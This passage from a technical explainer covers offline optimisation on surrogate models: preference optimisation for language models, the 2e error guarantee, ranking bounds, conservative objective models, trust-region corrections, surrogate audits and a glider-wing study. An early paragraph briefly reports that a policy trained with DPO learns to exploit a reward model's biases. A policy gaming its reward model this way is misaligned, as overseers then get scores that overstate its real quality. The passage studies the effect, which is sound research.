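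Sampling new answers without labelling them is a compromise that takes less work. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes hybrid preference optimisation, which keeps the DPO loss on the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's current answers. This restores the penalty on unseen answers. In the three-answer example, it would favour the policy in the last row of the table over the others with the same DPO loss.

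Repeated rounds of DPO usually beat a single round on fixed data. In practice, a model often labels the new comparisons in these rounds, which makes the benefit of new data harder to measure. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) attributes much of the advantage of repeated rounds to their separate preference model, based on controlled experiments. Zhang trained such a model on the fixed data and used its predictions to train the policy. This method performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time.

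New answers can even make the results worse if the labels come from a flawed model. *CroCo* (2026) compared DPO on fixed and new answers, using the same reward model to score both. Training on fixed answers raised the evaluation score by about 0.6 within 200 steps, while training on new ones kept it within 0.2 of the starting level. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, as in ordinary RLHF. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, but it shows that new answers are not enough without reliable labels.

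## Optimising designs on a model fitted to past data

Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Engineers and chemists face a similar problem when they fit a model to past measurements and then adjust a design, such as a protein, a wing or a material, to raise the model's score. The true objective f is the quality an experiment would measure. The surrogate s is the fitted model, which is like a reward model that scores designs instead of answers. In offline optimisation, nobody can measure a new design until the search is over, so the ratio test cannot be used.

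### How the search leaves the data

The most common search is gradient ascent, which Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, write as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇s(xₜ),

starting from a design in the data, with step size η. Only the design changes, while the model stays fixed.

Suppose a design has one adjustable number x and its true value is f(x) = 4x − x², so the best design is x = 2, with a value of 4. Someone has measured the designs x = 0, 0.5 and 1 and found values of 0, 1.75 and 3. The best-fitting line is s(x) = 0.08 + 3x. It explains 99% of the variation in the data, and its error is at most 0.17 between x = 0 and x = 1. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to x.

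| Steps | Design x | Model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.08 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.78 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 4 | 12.08 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 21.08 | −21 |

The first three steps do improve the design, but the score rises just as steadily afterwards, so you can't tell from it when to stop. The problem is usually worse with hundreds of variables, because the search can move in whichever direction the model overrates most.

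### The 2e guarantee

Suppose the surrogate's error is at most e everywhere in the region the search covers. Let x̂ be the design with the highest score in that region and x* the design with the highest true value. Then

f(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − e ≥ s(x*) − e ≥ f(x*) − 2e.

The first and last inequalities use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because x̂ has the highest score. The chosen design is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one in the region. The 2e limit can't be improved without further assumptions. If two designs are worth 1 and 1 − 2e, a surrogate could give both a score of 1 − e, and the search might pick the worse one.

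By the same argument, the errors that matter are how much s overestimates the chosen design and how much it underestimates the best one, because the loss is at most their sum.

The value of e depends on the range of designs the search may consider. In the example, e is 0.17 for designs between 0 and 1, and the best design is worth 3. Between 0 and 2, e is 2.08 and the best design is worth 4. The search happens to find that design, although the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 4.17. Between 0 and 4, e is 12.08 and the search picks a design worth 0. A wider range may contain better designs, but it weakens the guarantee. Measurements between 0 and 1 don't reveal how large e is over a wider range.

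### Why test error says little about e

Test error is an average over designs that resemble the data, while e is a maximum over designs the search could reach. More data doesn't necessarily close the gap between them. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can query such a function can minimise it efficiently, and a number of samples polynomial in the number of variables is enough to predict its values accurately on average. But no algorithm that sees only polynomially many samples can guarantee a design whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum, whatever distribution the samples come from. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. The samples determine the value of almost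 every design but, with high probability, not the part of the grouping that identifies the best one.

### Rankings and search paths

A search can find the best design from a correct ranking, without exact values. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best in every pool of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε. If it reversed such a pair, it would fail on the pool containing just those two. The 2e guarantee follows because errors of at most e can't reverse the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than 2e.

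Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study the chance that a model ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. If the true values differ by at least γ, a reversal requires an error of at least γ/2 on one of the designs. The chance of a reversal is therefore at most

(4/γ²) · (M₁ + M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the mean squared errors on near-optimal designs and on the rest. If both are 0.01, the limit is 32% for a difference of 0.5 but 200%, which is no limit at all, for a difference of 0.2. Training the model directly on rankings avoids the division by γ². Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking has the better guarantee when γ is small, provided the model ranks its training data well and those data aren't too different from near-optimal designs.

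That last condition is often the hardest to meet. Their bound for ranking includes a term for the mismatch between the data and near-optimal designs, which they identify as the main source of error. Their bound for regression has no such term, so comparing the bounds doesn't show which method is better when the data are far from any good design. They also show that if that distance is large enough, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

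Six months later, Qian and colleagues, three of whom were also on Lyu's team, proposed a different condition. The model needs to be accurate only along the path that a particular search algorithm takes. They prove that accurate gradients along the path are enough for gradient descent on convex functions. For greedy and local search on functions with diminishing returns, accurate values along the path are enough.

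Both papers reject average accuracy as a standard, but they require accuracy on different designs. If a model ranks the best designs above all others, gradient ascent could still stop at a false peak between the data and those designs. That model would meet Lyu and colleagues' condition but not Qian and colleagues'. Another model could be accurate along the path to a good design but overrate designs that the search never visits, which would break only Lyu and colleagues' condition. Past data can't confirm either condition, because nobody has measured the near-optimal designs or most of the path.

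Lyu and colleagues therefore shape the training data to look more like near-optimal designs. Qian and colleagues instead build artificial paths of improving designs from the data, train a generative model on these paths and use the model to propose new designs.

### Matching gradients

Gradient ascent uses only the surrogate's slopes, which can be exactly right even when its values are far off, as with f(x) + 100. Small errors in value don't guarantee small errors in slope either. The surrogate f(x) + 0.01 · sin(1000x) is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10. By the 2e guarantee, the design at this surrogate's highest point is at most 0.02 worse than the true best, but gradient ascent is unlikely to find that design because it can stop at the top of any ripple.

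An accurate surrogate gradient is enough to locate the true optimum when the true objective has a single optimum and its curvature is at least μ in every direction. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most g. Where the surrogate's gradient is zero, the true gradient is at most g, so the true optimum is at most g/μ away. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization*. They trained networks on both the values and the derivatives of simulated flows, and got more reliable shape designs than from networks trained on values alone.

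Laboratory measurements rarely include derivatives. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Hoang and colleagues that uses pairs of measured designs instead. For each pair, the method compares the measured difference in value with the surrogate's slope added up along the straight line between the two designs. That total equals the difference between the surrogate's scores for the two designs, so the method fits differences and ignores any constant offset. Fadhel and colleagues report that it works well with large datasets but poorly with small ones, so they first train the surrogate on many synthetic functions that resemble the data and then fine-tune it on the real measurements.

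### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021 to counter overestimates directly. During training, they run the search from designs in the data for a fixed number of steps and lower the scores of the designs it reaches. The loss is

average of ½(s(x) − y)² + α · (average score of reached designs − average score of designs in the data),

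where y is the measured value and α sets the strength of the penalty. As the model changes, so do the designs the search reaches, which means the penalty follows the search.

In the straight-line example, if the search takes ten steps with η = 0.1, training settles at a slope of 3/(1 + 6α).

| α | Slope | Search ends at | Model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 12.08 | 0 |
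| 0.05 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 8.06 | 2.29 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 3.67 |

With α = 1/3, the search ends at the best design. A stronger penalty stops the search before it gets there, though the result is still better than anything in the data. A weak penalty of α = 0.05 leaves almost half of the overestimate. The right α depends on f beyond x = 1, where there are no measurements.

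Trabucco and colleagues reported that their models outperformed several earlier methods at designing protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials, among other problems. Researchers now usually compare such methods on Design-Bench, a set of tasks in which a method proposes designs using only a fixed dataset and the benchmark scores them. Fadhel and colleagues note that the data come mostly from low-scoring designs, so a method has to extrapolate to do well.

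Newer methods limit extrapolation in other ways. Yang and colleagues cap how far a score can exceed the average of the nearest measured designs, and require the model to be less certain far from the data. In *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) generate designs with a model trained to imitate the data and adjust only the inputs that steer it. This tends to keep the designs realistic while the surrogate guides them towards higher scores.

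Both papers report the best overall results on Design-Bench, as do Qian and colleagues. They can't all be right about the field as a whole, and they compare different sets of methods and tasks. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues used four tasks, while Qian and colleagues used five. Qian and colleagues' method had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods, so about two others beat it on a typical task. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods are.

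### Correcting a cheap model as the search proceeds

Engineers often have a detailed simulation that is slow but usable, so they can search on a faster model and check the results against the simulation from time to time. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* how to do this with a guarantee that the search would solve the original problem. Earlier researchers had mostly analysed whether it would solve the approximate one.

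Their framework, which Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, calls approximation management, requires the cheap model to match both the value and the gradient of f at the current design. One way to ensure this is to add a correction to the cheap model a:

aₖ(x) = a(x) + [f(xₖ) − a(xₖ)] + [∇f(xₖ) − ∇a(xₖ)]ᵀ(x − xₖ).

The corrected model aₖ matches the value and gradient of f at xₖ, however poor the original model was. The search then finds a design within a trust region that improves the value of aₖ, evaluates f at that design, applies the ratio test and builds a new correction.

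In the example, the true slope at x = 1 is 2, so the correction turns the fitted line into 3 + 2(x − 1). With a trust region of radius 0.5, the search moves to 1.5, where the model predicts a gain of 1 and the true gain is 0.75. The next correction has slope 1 and moves the search to 2. The true slope there is zero, so the search stops at the best design. A model that is quick to compute and has the right curvature would do better. For example, correcting 6x − x² at x = 1 gives exactly 4x − x², the true objective.

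Alexandrov and colleagues show that the convergence guarantee for ordinary trust-region methods also holds for corrected models of any kind. The fast model can change between steps, and the ratio indicates when a more detailed model might be worthwhile. The method needs the gradient of f, which many simulations can provide but a laboratory experiment usually can't.

### Proposing steps or replacing gradients

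When f provides values but no gradients, a method can estimate the gradient by changing one variable at a time, which takes n + 1 evaluations for n variables. A fitted network could either replace that estimate or propose extra designs to evaluate with f. In Bian and Xie's benchmark, only proposing designs helped. None of the steps based on the network's gradients passed the test on the true objective, and the method had to return to ordinary gradient estimates 678 times.

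Their measurements of gradient error help explain this. Within a radius of 3.2 around the starting point, the network's largest gradient error was 157% of the typical true gradient. At a radius of 0.07 it was 7.5%, and shrinking the radius further to 0.01 only reduced it to about 5.5%. Adding a second layer to the network didn't reduce the error at small radii.

Bian and Xie also found that a proposal was more likely to fail when the network's gradient was long relative to the ordinary estimate, which can be checked without extra evaluations. In the quarter of cases with the lowest ratio of the two lengths, evaluating f confirmed the next proposal 48% of the time, compared with 4.5% in the quarter with the highest. But skipping the unpromising proposals wasn't worthwhile, because a rejected proposal wastes only one evaluation, while a successful one can save a whole gradient estimate.

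Checking against f works only if the check is reliable. In an inventory simulation with random demand, noise made the original acceptance test fail, and adding a network brought no gain over the base method. Making the test robust to noise lowered the cost by about 10, from a starting value between roughly 220 and 240.

### Auditing the choice a surrogate makes

Ma and Zhao propose testing a surrogate the way people will use it. An auditor draws a random pool of candidates, measures only the design that the surrogate scores highest, and repeats this with new pools. A round fails if the design's measured value falls short of its score by more than a set tolerance. If none of 300 rounds fails, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a run only 5% of the time.

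Testing the surrogate on random designs would take far more measurements. If it overrates a share p of all designs, the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is overrated can be as high as N · p. Guaranteeing that this chance is below 1% for pools of 100 therefore requires p below 0.0001, and showing that p is this low takes about 30,000 measurements without finding an overrated design.

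Ma and Zhao tested this on three tasks in which they knew the true value of every candidate: 1,152 and 576 settings for two standard learning methods, and 15,625 neural network architectures. On one task, they fitted the same kind of linear model twice. The two fits overrated almost the same share of random designs, 24.7% and 25.2%. The difference between them appeared only when the researchers used each fit to choose designs from pools of 1,000 and measured those designs, because one fit never failed and the other always did.

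They then used 432 fitted models to compare how well several diagnostics predicted the value lost by trusting the surrogate's choice among 100 candidates. The table shows each diagnostic's range of rank correlations with that loss over six conditions.

| Diagnostic | Correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| R² | 0.33–0.80 |
| Share of random pairs in the wrong order | 0.56–0.86 |
| Audit of favourites, 120 rounds | 0.80–0.94 |

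This audit records how often a single new candidate is clearly better than the favourite. It should predict the loss well, since it simulates the selection that causes the loss. The result for random pairs also qualifies the case for ranking, because a model can order most pairs correctly and still make mistakes among the top candidates.

The audit was still necessary with conservative training. Ma and Zhao trained models to predict low, so that only about 20% of true values should fall below the prediction. This is simpler than using conservative objective models. On one task, two such models rarely overrated the design they ranked highest. On another, one of two models with identical settings overrated its top-ranked design in 30% of pools of 100, while the other did well.

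An audit applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so retraining the model or changing the source requires a new audit. Even so, in a campaign of 100 designs, audited selection needed 14 times fewer measurements than random testing to find architectures in the top 1%, including the measurements used for training and the audit. A smarter search on the true objective would probably reduce that advantage.

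These audits need new measurements, so they don't solve the purely offline problem. Someone with only past data could run an audit on held-out designs, but these would not include the unfamiliar designs that gradient ascent reaches.

### A distance limit for glider wings

A simpler safeguard is to reject designs too far from the data. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) combined such a limit with error bars, then tested the selected designs. They ran 150,000 airflow simulations and fitted five networks to about half of them. For each candidate wing and flight condition, they measured the average distance to the 20 nearest training examples. They rejected any with an average above 1.38, because 95% of held-out examples fell below that value.

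Fath Lipaei and colleagues also used the disagreement between the five networks to set error bars, which they made wide enough to cover all 14 relevant outputs at once for 95% of held-out examples. A wing had to meet the lift and load requirements even at the unfavourable end of these bars. Of 16,384 candidate shapes, 13,418 passed the distance limit at all three flight speeds and 2,998 passed every test. The team settled on 20 wings before running any new simulations, then simulated each wing at three speeds, for 60 runs in total.

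| | Ordinary held-out examples | Examples from extreme regions | Selected wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in standard deviations | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| All 14 outputs within the error bars | 94.7% | 73.8% | 96.7% |

Selection hardly increased the error, and all 60 runs met the requirements. For the wing with the lowest drag, the surrogate's upper limit on drag was 29.8 newtons, and the simulated drag was 27.2 newtons. The networks' disagreement alone would have been a poor estimate of the error, since the unadjusted error bars covered all 14 outputs in only 10 of the 60 runs.

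This was an easier problem than most offline tasks. The training data covered the whole range of shapes, and the search screened a fixed list of candidates from that range instead of following the surrogate's gradient. All the selected wings were within the distance limit, so the 60 runs can't show how much the limit contributed. Some indirect evidence suggests that it helped, because it would have excluded about 60% of the examples from extreme regions, where errors were almost three times as large. The new runs also used the same simulator as the training data. That simulator leaves out skin friction and can't model large areas of separated flow, so the test doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts a real wing's behaviour.
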